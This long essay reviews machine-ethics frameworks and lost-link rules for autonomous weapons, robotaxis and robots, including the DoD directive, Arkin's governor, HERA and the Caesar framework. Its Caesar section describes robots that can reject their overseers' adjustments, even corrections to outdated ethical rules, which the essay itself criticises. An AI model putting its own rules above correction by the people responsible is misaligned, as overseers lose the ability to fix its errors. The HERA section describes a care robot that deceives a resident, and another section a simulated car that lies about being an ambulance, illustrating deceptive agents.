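US policy on autonomy in weapons once contained an unusually clear rule for a lost link. The rule, in the 2012 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, applied to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. If communications degraded or failed, the weapon was not to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

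The rule allowed a system to act on its last instruction. According to an article in Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an armed drone that loiters before it strikes, could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection. A human chose the target, but once the connection was lost, nobody could call off the attack if a family walked into view.

The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not contain the clause. Its nearest equivalent requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. If the link is down, it cannot obtain that input, so it would have to stop. But losing the link does not by itself trigger this rule,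 so a weapon that is out of contact but still within its limits may carry on.

Removing the 2012 clause makes less practical difference than it first appears. Senior officials could already approve weapons that fell outside the clause. Under the 2023 text, a weapon that starts to choose its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it generally needs senior approval before development and again before use. However, the 2023 text lacks the earlier plain instruction, which an engineer could test by cutting the link and checking that the weapon picks no new target.

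The 2023 text does cover communication failures more generally. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it repeats a 2012 list of causes of failure, which includes degraded communications and jamming. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of such failures. However, the directive defines minimising as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as achieving the lowest possible risk.

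The directive does not require senior review for some weapons that defend bases against sudden attack, including networked ones at a distance from the base, as long as an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. Supervision means that the operator can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. A broken link removes that ability, and with it the reason for the exemption, but the directive has no separate rule for what the weapon must then do.

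A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the 2023 version within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried revision that shortens testing or limits the judgement of commanders and operators. The 90 days ended in early September, so it is worth checking whether the Department has replaced the 2023 version before relying on it.

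### Whether a weak link calls for more autonomy or for staying off the road

One response to a weak link is to let the machine decide more. A machine that can cope alone is safer than one that depends on supervisors who may not answer in time. Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars more information so that they can cross junctions unaided when the traffic lights are out. An article in War on the Rocks makes the same case for weapons. It argues that autonomous weapons become more important as American forces prepare to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and that the human judgement that counts is the decision to authorise force before a weapon is deployed. This is compatible with meaningful human control, which never required a live connection.

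The argument shows that a machine needs to cope alone, but the machine may still be unable to. Waymo's cars asked for confirmation because the software or its developers had some doubt, and removing the request shortens the queue without resolving that doubt. Whether the change is safe depends on how often staff used to correct the car. If they corrected it once in 10,000 requests, the check was mostly a waste of time, but if they corrected it once in fifty, removing the check will regularly lead to bad decisions on the road. Waymo's account of the blackout does not include this figure, and a regulator ought to ask for it.

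In war, the enemy can also break the link on purpose. If a weapon gains authority when it loses contact, an enemy with a jammer can choose when to remove the human from the decision, possibly while the weapon is flying over a hospital. Defenders of autonomy can reply, also correctly, that any jammer can defeat a weapon that aborts its mission whenever it loses contact. These points suggest that a commander should launch a weapon only with limits on target, area and time that would be acceptable if contact were lost for good. Such limits are much easier to set for shooting down missiles above a base than for finding fighters in a town.

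The opposite response, which few of Waymo's critics call for, is to keep the machine out of service until the link improves. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, propose requiring extra permits for fleets above a certain size. Cummings wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman thinks regulators should demand some proof that a company could handle an earthquake.

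Refusing to deploy also has drawbacks, which vary with the service. A patient in a remote hospital may have no other surgeon, so remote surgery over a mediocre link could still be the best option, as long as the local team can keep the patient alive if the link fails. A taxi passenger usually has other ways to get home, although the city's rail services also cut back during the blackout.

The operator should ask what the machine would do if the whole fleet lost its link for as long as an outage could plausibly last. If that behaviour is acceptable, a poor connection is no reason to keep the machine out of service. Otherwise, the operator must either deploy fewer machines or show that they can manage alone. In the invented example, a regulator that planned for one request every six minutes would license at most 70 cars for ten staff, and the operator could add more once it had hired more staff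 or shown that its cars needed less help.

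## Testing frameworks that put ethics inside one machine

Even after designers give people every decision that can wait, the machines will still have to make some choices. For example, when the gaps are short and a collision is unavoidable, car 2 must choose how hard to brake before any supervisor could reply. Its designers must decide whether and how to give it ethical reasoning for such moments.

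### Whether to build ethical reasoning at all

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins have criticised the usual reasons for making artificial moral agents, while Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan have defended making them.

Tolmeijer and colleagues collect several reasons for building ethics into machines. Machines increasingly make decisions that affect people, who need to be able to rely on them. Turning an ethical theory into a program may help philosophers understand the theory. Robots might also behave better than humans one day, though the early prototypes give this little support. When Winfield, Michael and colleagues wrote *Machine Ethics*, they knew of only five experimental demonstrations, all in laboratories and with very limited ethics.

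Some critics hold that a machine should not act autonomously where people disagree about the right action. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that not acting is also a moral choice, and that keeping such machines out of use would forgo benefits such as fewer road accidents. They are right about inaction, as when a robotaxi stands in front of an ambulance. But they are defending letting machines act, and a machine can act well without reasoning about ethics. Even the distance a self-driving car keeps from others helps determine how risk is shared (Poszler, 2024, *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*), and a designer can fix that distance in advance.

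Another objection is that these robots are merely very safe, or "safety plus". Winfield and colleagues answer with the example of a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement. This keeps the child safe, but the intention behind it also makes it a moral act. They concede that robots have no intentions and attribute the good ones to the designers, which seems right.

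Building ethical reasoning into a machine is worthwhile when a choice that could cause harm remains, no person can make it in time, and the situations vary too much for a fixed answer. Car 2 meets these conditions, but the purchasing agents don't.

### The ethical governor

According to Winfield and colleagues' overview, the earliest practical proposal was Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a filter designed to block forbidden actions by autonomous weapons. The robot's ordinary controller proposes a response to what the sensors detect. The governor checks this response against constraints drawn from the laws of war, then allows or blocks it. Nallur sees two advantages in such constraints: they can give mathematical certainty that the system will never reach a particular state, and the program can report which constraint blocked an action.

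That certainty extends only to what the program can represent. Nallur says that no known governor could judge proportionality, which means weighing the harm of an attack against its military purpose. More generally, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) write in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that rules contain words such as "hospital" while sensors supply streams of numbers, so somebody has to choose one way to turn the numbers into the word. They think rule-based methods work best in limited domains where designers can predict the context.

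Arkin did not test his original proposal on real robots. He later worked with Shim and Pettinatti on a robot whose governor monitored conversations between a patient and a healthcare adviser. The robot could detect how loudly the patient spoke, when the patient stood up to leave, and when the adviser asked the patient to take a medicine. In one scenario, the robot might warn that the patient had reacted badly to the medicine before.

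A plain filter cannot select an action when every action breaks a rule. If car 2 must never cause a collision, its governor will block every braking rate in the case with short gaps. Charisi and colleagues describe a version that avoids this by ranking its principles, perhaps with "do no harm" above "do not damage property", and choosing the least unethical action. It relies on other parts of the system to identify which principles each action would breach, so an error there leads directly to a bad choice.

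A governor also fails to limit the total harm that several machines cause together. Suppose each of five armed drones may attack only if it predicts that it will harm no more than two civilians. Five attacks on one street could harm ten civilians without any drone exceeding its limit. The designers would have to add a shared limit, so that an attack by one drone reduces the number of civilians the others may harm. Each drone would then need a reliable record of the others' attacks, and a rule for what to do when it cannot get one.

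The local veto is still worth keeping as the last check before a machine acts. It needs no communication link, and it applies whether the proposal came from the machine's own planner, another machine or a supervisor. For example, the paying agent could have a rule against sending money to a recently changed account unless staff have telephoned the supplier. This rule would stop the fraud even after the other two agents had been deceived.

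Designers should base the veto on outcomes, because a ban on particular manoeuvres can rule out a good joint plan. If car 2's governor vetoes anything less than full braking when there is an obstacle ahead, it will block the gentle braking that saves car 3.

### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, use prediction where Arkin uses fixed rules. Their consequence engine repeats the following steps every half a second:

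1. It receives the positions and directions of the robot and of anyone nearby.
2. It simulates each action the robot could take, looking ten seconds ahead and including the other parties' movements.
3. It scores the danger to each party, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal.
4. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, it passes on the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it passes on those least dangerous to the human, even if they endanger the robot.

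The robot's ordinary controller then chooses from the remaining actions. Robohub's *ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges* describes this as inhibiting unsafe actions.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a person walking towards a hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
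| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into human before the fall |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |

Only the third action lowers the danger to the human, so the engine chooses it. A governor with a simple rule against touching people would have blocked it.

They tested the engine on a small wheeled robot in an arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Alone, the robot avoided the hole every time. They then added a second robot, which stood in for a human and could not detect the hole. The first robot headed it off in every run.

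In the third trial, two such robots moved towards the hole from equal distances. Over 33 runs, the first robot rescued neither of them in 14, one in 16 and both in three. The engine gave neither victim priority, so in some runs the robot tried to save both and reached neither. Winfield calls one of these runs "really great dithering" in a blog post, *on internal models part 2 ethical robot* (2014). The successes came from chance differences in where and when the robots started, which sometimes led the engine to detect one danger slightly earlier. Picking one victim at random and sticking with the choice would probably have worked better.

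Vanderelst and Winfield's humanoid robot has a similar layer. In four experiments reported in *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), the robot protected a second humanoid, which again stood in for a person.

The 2014 robot relied on equipment outside its own body. External cameras tracked the robots, and the engine ran on a laptop that communicated with the robot over WiFi. If that link had failed, the robot would have lost its ethical reasoning. Anyone specifying such a system should therefore check where the reasoning runs as well as whose decisions it governs.

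### Two sound engines, one victim

The robots in need of rescue had no engines of their own. Suppose that two lifeguard robots, A and B, run the same engine and share a dock beside a swimming pool. Ana and Ben get into trouble at the same moment. Either robot has a 90% chance of reaching Ana in time and an 80% chance of reaching Ben, but neither robot can save both. Each engine models the other robot as staying where it is.

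For each robot, going to Ana leaves 1.1 expected deaths (0.1 for Ana and 1 for Ben), while going to Ben leaves 1.2. So both robots go to Ana. The table gives the expected deaths for each combination, assuming the robots succeed or fail independently.

| | B goes to Ana | B goes to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Ana | 1.01 | 0.30 |
| A goes to Ben | 0.30 | 1.04 |

Each engine correctly chose the better of its own options, given its assumption, but Ben is certain to drown. Sending a second robot to Ana reduced her risk by only nine percentage points.

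Better prediction does not solve the problem, because two robots can keep switching targets even when either one alone would have gone straight to one person. If each robot predicts that the other will go to Ana, both will go to Ben. Half a second later, each detects the other heading for Ben and turns back towards Ana.

The simulation can still help estimate each robot's chances, but the designers have to add a way to tell the robots apart and divide the work between them. For example, A could always go to Ana and send B a message saying so, while B goes to Ben if the message arrives and to Ana if it does not. If the link loses one message in ten, the expected number of deaths is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 1.01, or about 0.37.

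The scores also need protection from mistakes. Nallur warns that a small coding error, even a typo, could reverse such a robot's priorities. In a fleet, one update containing such an error would reverse every machine's priorities at once.

### HERA

HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) is a software library for judging one situation by several ethical principles. A modeller specifies the possible actions and their consequences, what causes what, what the agent intends by each action, and how good or bad each action and consequence is (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017, *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*).

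In the runaway trolley problem, one person dies if the bystander throws the switch, and five people die if the bystander does not. Each death counts −1 and each survival +1. Throwing the switch scores −1 + 5 = 4, and leaving it alone scores 1 − 5 = −4.

Each principle is a logical formula that the program checks against this model. The utilitarian principle permits an action if no alternative has a higher total. The Pareto principle permits an action unless some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. The principle of double effect permits a good act with a harmful side effect if the good outweighs the harm, but it never permits harm as the aim or the means.

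The principles disagree about a care robot that falsely tells the elderly Mr Smith it will be sent to the junkyard unless he exercises. The lie makes him healthier. The utilitarian principle requires the lie. The principle of double effect forbids it because Mr Smith's false belief is the means of improving his health. The Pareto principle permits either choice, since each is better in one respect and worse in another. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot could respond to such disagreement by hesitating and asking a person. A networked system that does this needs a fallback for when nobody answers.

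HERA's definition of a cause creates a less obvious problem for groups. Under this definition, an action causes a result only if the result would not have happened without it. In one of Lindner and colleagues' dilemmas, a boat will sink unless the crew throw the heaviest passenger overboard. Throwing him into the sea therefore does not count as causing his death, because he would have drowned anyway.

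If two robotaxis stop one behind the other in an ambulance's path, moving only one would still leave the way blocked. An investigator who used this definition would therefore conclude that neither car had delayed the ambulance. Halpern's fuller definitions allow a combination of actions to be a cause. Lindner and colleagues mention these definitions but did not need them for their single-agent examples, though a networked version of their framework would need them.

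It would need other additions too. Every option in HERA contains exactly one action, so the modeller would have to define options such as "A moves and B stays". The models also exclude loops, in which two things affect each other, so two cars that keep adjusting to one another would need a new set of variables for each moment. Nallur points out that a human has to build the causal model in advance and that the machine cannot revise it when circumstances change.

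The practice of writing the principles separately from the facts is worth keeping because it lets reviewers see whether they disagree about what a machine will cause or about whether that outcome is acceptable. HERA seems better suited to reviewing plans before deployment than to controlling a car in an emergency.

### The risk-distributing planner

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, treat road ethics as a question of who bears how much risk. They define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimate harm from the masses and speeds of those involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether a person is protected by a vehicle, and they deliberately exclude age, gender and property damage.

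At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths and calculates the risk each one poses to every road user. It sorts the paths into levels of validity, partly according to whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk. It then follows the lowest-cost path at the highest available level. Cost normally includes risk, comfort and progress towards the destination, but if no valid path exists, it includes only risk.

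Four principles make up the cost of risk, each with an adjustable weight:

- Overall risk is the average risk to all road users.
- Equality is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
- Priority for the worst-off uses the greatest possible harm to anyone, however unlikely.
- Responsibility reduces the weight given to people who create the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules, though never to zero.

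(The printed formula repeats the term for overall risk where the one for responsibility belongs, but the explanation beside it makes the intention clear.)

Suppose one path gives a car's passenger a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist a risk of 0.05, while another gives each of them 0.035. The first path has a slightly lower average risk (0.03 against 0.035) but a much larger difference between the two people's risks (0.04 against 0). If these two principles have equal weight and nothing else differs, the first path scores 0.07 and the second 0.035. The planner chooses the second path because its score is lower, which shifts risk from the cyclist to the passenger.

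But the same arithmetic can make the planner choose a path that is worse for everyone. If the only alternative to the first path gives both people a risk of 0.06, its cost is 0.06 and the planner chooses it. HERA's Pareto principle would rule that path out, so a designer could apply that principle before the planner compares costs.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, weighting its principles equally. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, risks to the car were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were significantly lower under the ethical one. The harm in simulated accidents broadly followed the same pattern, except that harm to pedestrians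 and cyclists was about the same under both planners. They attribute this discrepancy partly to the small number of accidents.

The simulated traffic did not react to the car, so the evaluation left out the responsibility principle. The experiment also could not show what happens when several cars use the planner. For example, two cars might approach each other on a narrow road, each about to pass a cyclist on its own side, with a metre between their paths. If each planner predicts that the other car will keep straight and moves its own car 60 centimetres towards the middle to protect the cyclist, the paths will overlap by 20 centimetres. The planner recalculates constantly, so the cars might correct this in time, but if both retreat they may endanger both cyclists.

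*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can minimise risk from the perspective of any road user. This would help car 2 detect that the safest braking for itself is dangerous for car 3. But the planner would still choose only car 2's braking, so the cars also need a way to exchange and agree on their intended paths.

The responsibility principle makes false messages more dangerous. If a car wrongly reports that another has run a red light, the planner could give less weight to the safety of the people inside the accused car. A networked planner should not give anyone's safety less weight because of an unverified message. The planner's probabilities are a better basis for extending it to networked cars. It already treats other people's movements as uncertain, so it could also allow for a small chance that car 3's report about its brakes is wrong.

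### Planning when people disagree about ethics

The planner's designers must choose its weights, but people may disagree about which moral theory is right. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for planning sequences of actions under this moral uncertainty. The people who approve the system choose several theories and may rank some above others.

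The method draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of hypothetical retrospection, which means imagining looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. For example, suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it will have reason to regret missing the chance to save lives, but if it researches the drug and fails, it will have no reason for regret, because the risk was worth taking at the time.

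The program first finds the policies that no other policy beats in every respect. A policy states what to do in each situation at each time. The program then looks for objections to every possible outcome of each of these policies. There is an objection under a theory if another policy led to a better outcome and people could have expected beforehand that it would do better. To score a policy, the program multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of objections to it and adds up the results. It chooses the policy with the lowest score.

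Kolker and colleagues tested this on a dilemma in which Hal has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. His next delivery is 200 minutes away. Without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each ten-minute period, and Carla has a 10% chance. When the two people's welfare ranks equally, the program selects stealing, with a score of 0.109. When Carla's welfare takes priority, Hal must stay at home. Adding an absolute rule against stealing, at equal rank, does not change the decision but raises the score to 0.237. If the rule permits theft with compensation, Hal leaves as much money as he can.

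The score shows how much reasonable objection remains even to the best policy. The ranking matters more than the arithmetic, though, because it can determine whether Hal gets any insulin.

With this method, designers can plan for a failed link in advance, because a policy covers every situation they have modelled and "link lost" can be one of them. But the program assumes that the machine knows which situation it is in. Hal knows whether he has insulin, but the paying agent does not know whether a supplier's new bank details are genuine.

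Such a plan would represent other machines only as sources of chance. Kolker and colleagues mention work by Grandi, Lorini and Parker in which agents can be optimistic or pessimistic about what others will do. Neither attitude would settle the case of the two lifeguards. If each robot assumes the other will be no help, both go to Ana. If each assumes the other will rescue whichever child it doesn't go to itself, its two options tie at 0.30 and it has no reason to prefer either.

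### Results of the four tests

The table applies the four tests to each framework as its designers describe it.

| | Joint action | Faulty messages | Changes of autonomy | Traceable responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | Fails; checks one machine's action at a time | Partial; rules can demand confirmation, but a convincing falsehood gets through | Mostly passes; the same limits apply whoever gives the order | Partial; records which rule blocked an action, but not who caused harm by permitted ones |
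| Consequence engine | Fails; predicts other machines but cannot divide work with them | Fails; simulates only one version of the facts | Partial; keeps running, but has no rule for conflicting orders | Partial; investigators can inspect predictions and scores if the machine stores them |
| HERA | Fails; each option is one agent's action | Fails; treats the modelled facts as certain | Partial; can refer a disagreement to a person, but needs a fallback | Partial; gives explicit reasons, but can miss shared causes |
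| Risk-distributing planner | Partial; counts risk to everyone, but plans for one car | Partial; allows for uncertain movement, but not for lies | Partial; has levels for bad situations, but none for a lost link | Partial; the weights are explicit, but somebody must take responsibility for them |
| Planning under moral uncertainty | Fails; other machines are only a source of chance | Partial; allows for chance, but assumes the current situation is known | Passes if the designers model the change | Mostly passes; reviewers can reproduce the arguments and see the rankings |

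The conclusions about autonomy are tentative because none of the experiments included a lost link or a handover to a supervisor. The frameworks do worst on joint action because each selects an action for only one machine. Making them compare combinations of actions could address this, but the computation required grows quickly.

### The cost of considering every combination

If each machine has five possible actions, two machines have 5 × 5 = 25 joint actions and ten have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. Winfield and colleagues' engine could simulate about 30 actions in half a second. The table optimistically assumes that simulating a joint action takes no longer than simulating one machine's action.

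| Machines | Joint actions | Time to simulate them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Less than 0.1 seconds |
| 2 | 25 | 0.4 seconds |
| 3 | 125 | 2 seconds |
| 5 | 3,125 | 52 seconds |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 45 hours |

A computer a thousand times faster would still take almost three minutes for ten machines, and each additional machine would multiply the time by five.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines this difficulty for ethical theories based on outcomes, duties and character. Its introductory example is choosing a salad from a salad bar. Picking every ingredient that tastes good by itself is quick, but sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may be disgusting together. Finding the best salad means considering every combination, and 30 ingredients allow more than a billion, which would take 34 years to consider at one per second. The three braking cars also have to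 be judged in combination.

In computer science, a problem is tractable if the time it takes to solve grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or cube. Finding the best salad is "NP-hard", meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it. Stenseke finds that most of the problems posed by the three families of theory are intractable, especially if the machine must satisfy the theory perfectly. The reasons include combinations of actions, uncertainty about causes, incomplete information and strategic behaviour by others. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case, however long it runs. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

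Complexity results of this kind usually concern finding the best possible answer in the worst case, so a machine may still find good answers in easier cases. A line of three cars may be easy to handle, and its passengers need a good plan more than a perfect one. Stenseke describes a trade-off between the ideal and the feasible. But his results do count against any maker's claim that a machine will always find the most ethical action in an open-ended environment.

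Sometimes the structure of the problem lets a program find an exact answer with little computation. In a line of ten cars with five possible actions each, a car can normally hit only the one in front or behind. A program can start at the back and find car 10's best response to each of car 9's actions, which takes 25 comparisons. It then uses those five results to find car 9's best response to each of car 8's actions, and continues to the front. The nine pairs of neighbours need 225 comparisons in total. The answer is as good as one from checking all 9,765,625 combinations, provided that the total harm is the sum of the harms between neighbours. The method becomes less accurate if one car can push another into a third, and it doesn't work at a crowded junction where any car might hit any other.

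Applying rules before calculating also reduces the number of combinations to evaluate. If a governor permits each of ten machines only two actions, the number falls to 1,024. The rules must still permit any action the group needs, such as car 2's gentle braking.

Kolker and colleagues' method took between 52 and 77 milliseconds on a laptop to solve versions of the insulin problem with 286 combinations of situation and time. They expect the time and memory it requires to grow exponentially, and recommend it for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny. To reduce both, they suggest looking only a few steps ahead or examining a random sample of possible outcomes.

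Both shortcuts can hide serious harm. With a short lookahead, the system may approve a robotaxi's move into a junction because the blocked exit lies beyond the last step it considers. With random sampling, a one-in-a-thousand disaster has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of a thousand. Increasing the sample to 5,000 reduces that chance to under 1% but takes five times as much computation. The specification should therefore state the sample size and who approved it, alongside the ethical weights.

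## Frameworks built for groups of machines

A machine with an ethical governor or a consequence engine can meet its own standards and still help cause a disaster, because it doesn't evaluate what the group does. Group frameworks base some ethical decisions on the relations between machines. The machines may evaluate one another's conduct, apply agreed checks to each other's requests, or follow rules written for the whole system.

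### Machines that judge one another

ETHICAA, a French research project on ethics and autonomous agents, started from the problem that machines may have to work with others whose ethics differ from their own. A program that trades shares for an ethical fund, for example, may follow the fund's principles but be unable to tell whether its trading partners do. *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) describes a process that an agent can use both to choose its own actions and to judge other agents.

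The process separates two kinds of moral knowledge. A theory of the good contains values, such as generosity, and rules that label actions as moral or immoral in particular situations. A theory of the right contains principles, ranked in order of preference, for reconciling morality with what the agent wants and can do. For example, a starving orphan who steals an apple breaks a moral rule, but the theft would still be acceptable under some principles.

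Their demonstration program plays Robin Hood, and reaches a decision in four steps:

1. It starts with beliefs and desires. Paul is poor, Prince John is rich and Robin is not poor. Robin wants to court Marian and to steal from the rich.
2. It works out which actions are possible and which ones Robin desires.
3. It applies his moral rules. Giving is generous, and generosity towards a poor person is moral.
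4. It tests each action against six ranked principles and chooses the action that satisfies the highest one.

| Action | Does Robin desire it? | Moral rules | Highest-ranked principle satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Paul | No | Moral | Second |
| Court Marian | Yes | No verdict | Third |
| Steal from Prince John | Yes | No verdict | Third |
| Wait | No | No verdict | Fifth |

No action satisfies the top principle, which requires an action to be possible, desired and moral. Giving to Paul is the only action that satisfies the second, a principle of duty, so the program chooses it. Courting Marian and giving to Paul each satisfy three of the six principles, so the choice between them depends on the ranking. The example has no rule against stealing from the rich, so if nobody were poor, robbing Prince John would tie for first with courting Marian.

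Robin then judges Little John, who has given money to Peter. Robin believes that Peter is rich, so he judges the gift unethical by his own beliefs and rules. Cointe and colleagues call this blind judgement. But Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and when Robin repeats the process with Little John's beliefs, he judges the gift ethical. A judge can also borrow another agent's moral rules or principles, for instance to assess a doctor by a medical code that does not bind the judge. A judge that has all of the other agent's beliefs, desires and rules can reproduce that agent's whole decision.

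A machine using blind judgement can therefore mistake a difference in information for a difference in values, and networked machines constantly have different information. When car 2 brakes gently to protect car 3, a car that has not detected car 3 would judge car 2's driving to be dangerous. Full judgement avoids this mistake, but manufacturers are unlikely to give competitors their cars' internal rules. A reasonable compromise is for each machine to share the facts it acted on, with timestamps, and keep the rest private.

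Even a fully informed judge can miss a joint failure, because the process assesses one agent's action at a time. The two lifeguard robots that both go to Ana while Ben drowns are identical, so if either judges the other, it will repeat the calculation it made for itself and approve the result. The process also has no degrees of rightfulness, and it considers single actions instead of longer plans.

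### From judgement to trust

Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2018), in *Ethics and autonomous agents*, turn these judgements into trust. An agent observes another for a while, judges each action, and calculates

score = total weight of the actions judged ethical ÷ total weight of all the actions observed.

The designer chooses the weights and the minimum score that counts as good conduct, such as 0.75. Suppose an agent has observed five actions and judged four of them ethical. With equal weights, the score is 0.8, which passes. The designer may also give recent actions more weight, which Boissier and colleagues describe as a way to represent forgiveness. If the unethical action came first and each later action counts double, the score rises to 0.89. But if the unethical action came last and counts double, the score falls to 0.67 and the observed agent loses its trusted status.

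An agent's moral rules can depend on how much it trusts other agents. It might have a rule against delegating tasks to agents known for unethical behaviour, or against judging an agent on too few observations. It can also trust another agent in one respect only, such as honesty. Boissier and colleagues implemented the method in a simulated market, where ethical agents trade shares alongside agents that place random orders. The ethical agents favour environmental values, and their rules class trading shares in a nuclear energy company as both moral and immoral, so they need ranked principles to decide whether to trade.

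An agent's conduct may look bad because the agent has different values, principles or information, and the score does not distinguish between these causes. The score also measures ethics rather than accuracy, which matters in the purchasing fraud. The reading agent has broken no rule and may have an excellent record, so its score stays high while it passes on the fraudster's claim. Trust of this kind is most useful to a machine that can choose its partners, such as a trading program. It is less useful to a car, which cannot choose who drives behind it.

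### The Caesar framework

In the Caesar framework, an agent mainly judges what others ask it to do. Frasheri and colleagues want to ask whether a collective decision by machines was ethical and who was accountable for it. They named the framework after Julius Caesar because his killing by a group of senators raises the same questions.

A Caesar agent has three layers. The first contains its ethical rules, its level of autonomy, and its role and rank, such as subordinate or nurse. The second contains its settings for security, safety and privacy. The third calculates how much to trust the other agents and people involved. The framework specifies how information passes between these layers, but developers decide how each one works.

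Frasheri and colleagues illustrate it with a care home staffed by people and robots. Suppose a nurse robot receives a message telling it to increase a resident's dose of a medicine. The robot handles the message as follows:

1. The first layer compares the request with the robot's ethical rules. A dose above the permitted limit would cause harm, so the robot can reject it immediately.
2. If the dose is within the limit, the second layer checks whether the sender has clearance to change it. A doctor has clearance, but a visitor does not.
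3. The third layer calculates trust from the sender's rank, their past conduct and the results of the earlier checks.
4. The first layer makes the final decision, which may be to act on the message or to exclude the sender from the process.

A request can succeed even if it breaches the settings. For example, an intern may offer to perform a procedure that normally requires a senior doctor. The second layer detects the breach, but the first layer may accept it if no senior doctor is available and the patient will otherwise die. If a request fails, a robot with a fixed level of autonomy stops and waits for a suitable supervisor, while one that can change its level may take on a more senior role and try to resolve the problem itself.

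People can join the process as leaders, peers or subordinates, or adjust a robot's security, safety and privacy settings. But each adjustment is a request that the robot may reject as unethical, and the robot may change from a person's proxy to their peer. This protects residents from a malicious member of staff, although it is dangerous if the robot's own rules are wrong. If a dose limit is out of date, for example, the robot will treat a doctor's attempt to correct it as a request for an overdose. A specification that uses Caesar should therefore let named people correct the ethical rules without the robot's approval, and should log every such correction.

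To support accountability, developers can record what each layer decided. If a robot lets a stranger into a locked room, the log may show that somebody got it to lower its security settings, though investigators would still have to find out how. Frasheri and colleagues recommend combining such logs with digital signatures, so that nobody can deny having sent a request. This requires extra storage and processing, and everyone involved loses some privacy.

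Frasheri and colleagues only discuss the care home, but they simulated five cars at a junction with a traffic light. Near the junction, each car broadcasts whether it is a priority vehicle, such as an ambulance, and the light turns green for any car that claims to be one. They compared four situations, with and without a genuine priority car and with and without a car that lied about having priority, and ran each 800 times with random starting points and destinations. On average, a lying car reached its destination sooner and delayed the others, including the genuine priority car.

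This experiment demonstrates the problem that Caesar is meant to solve but does not test the solution, because the simulated cars had no security settings and did not calculate trust. Frasheri and colleagues suggest that the cars could keep records of each other's claims, which would eventually reveal inconsistencies in the claims of a car that lies only sometimes. But a car that always claims to be an ambulance would show no inconsistency. Requiring a signed certificate from the body that licenses ambulances would expose both kinds of liar at the first junction.

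### Norms enforced by the environment

Both designs depend on each machine's internal workings, which is a weakness when the machines come from different makers. A norm applies to every agent in the system, however it reasons, and the system's operator can monitor compliance and enforce the norm from outside. Computer scientists call a system regulated this way a normative multi-agent system.

One way to enforce norms is to make violations impossible. An electronic institution is a software environment that gives each agent a role and delivers only the messages that the rules allow for that role at that stage. If the purchasing team worked inside one, the institution could hold any payment order for a new account until somebody in the role of finance clerk had confirmed the details by phone. The payment would fail even if all three agents accepted the fraudster's claims. But the institution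 is also a hub, so its failure would stop all purchasing.

No software environment can prevent a car on a road from braking too hard, so enforcement has to come afterwards, through fines or loss of reputation. These penalties deter a machine only if its designers or owners care about them.

Somebody also has to decide which rules to impose. Shoham and Tennenholtz pioneered work on such "social laws" in 1995, and Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, ask how to prevent bad outcomes with as few prohibitions as possible. In their example, factories A, B and C must each dump waste in a river once every three days. The fish survive if two factories dump on the same day but die if all three do. The table compares possible laws. Its last two columns come from counting combinations, and the final one assumes that each factory picks at random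 from its permitted days.

| What the law forbids | Lawful combinations | Lawful combinations that kill the fish | Chance of killing the fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| All but one day for each factory, all different | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| A on day 1, B on day 2, C on day 3 | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| A on day 1, B on day 2 | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| A on day 1 | 18 | 2 | 11% |
| Nothing | 27 | 3 | 11% |

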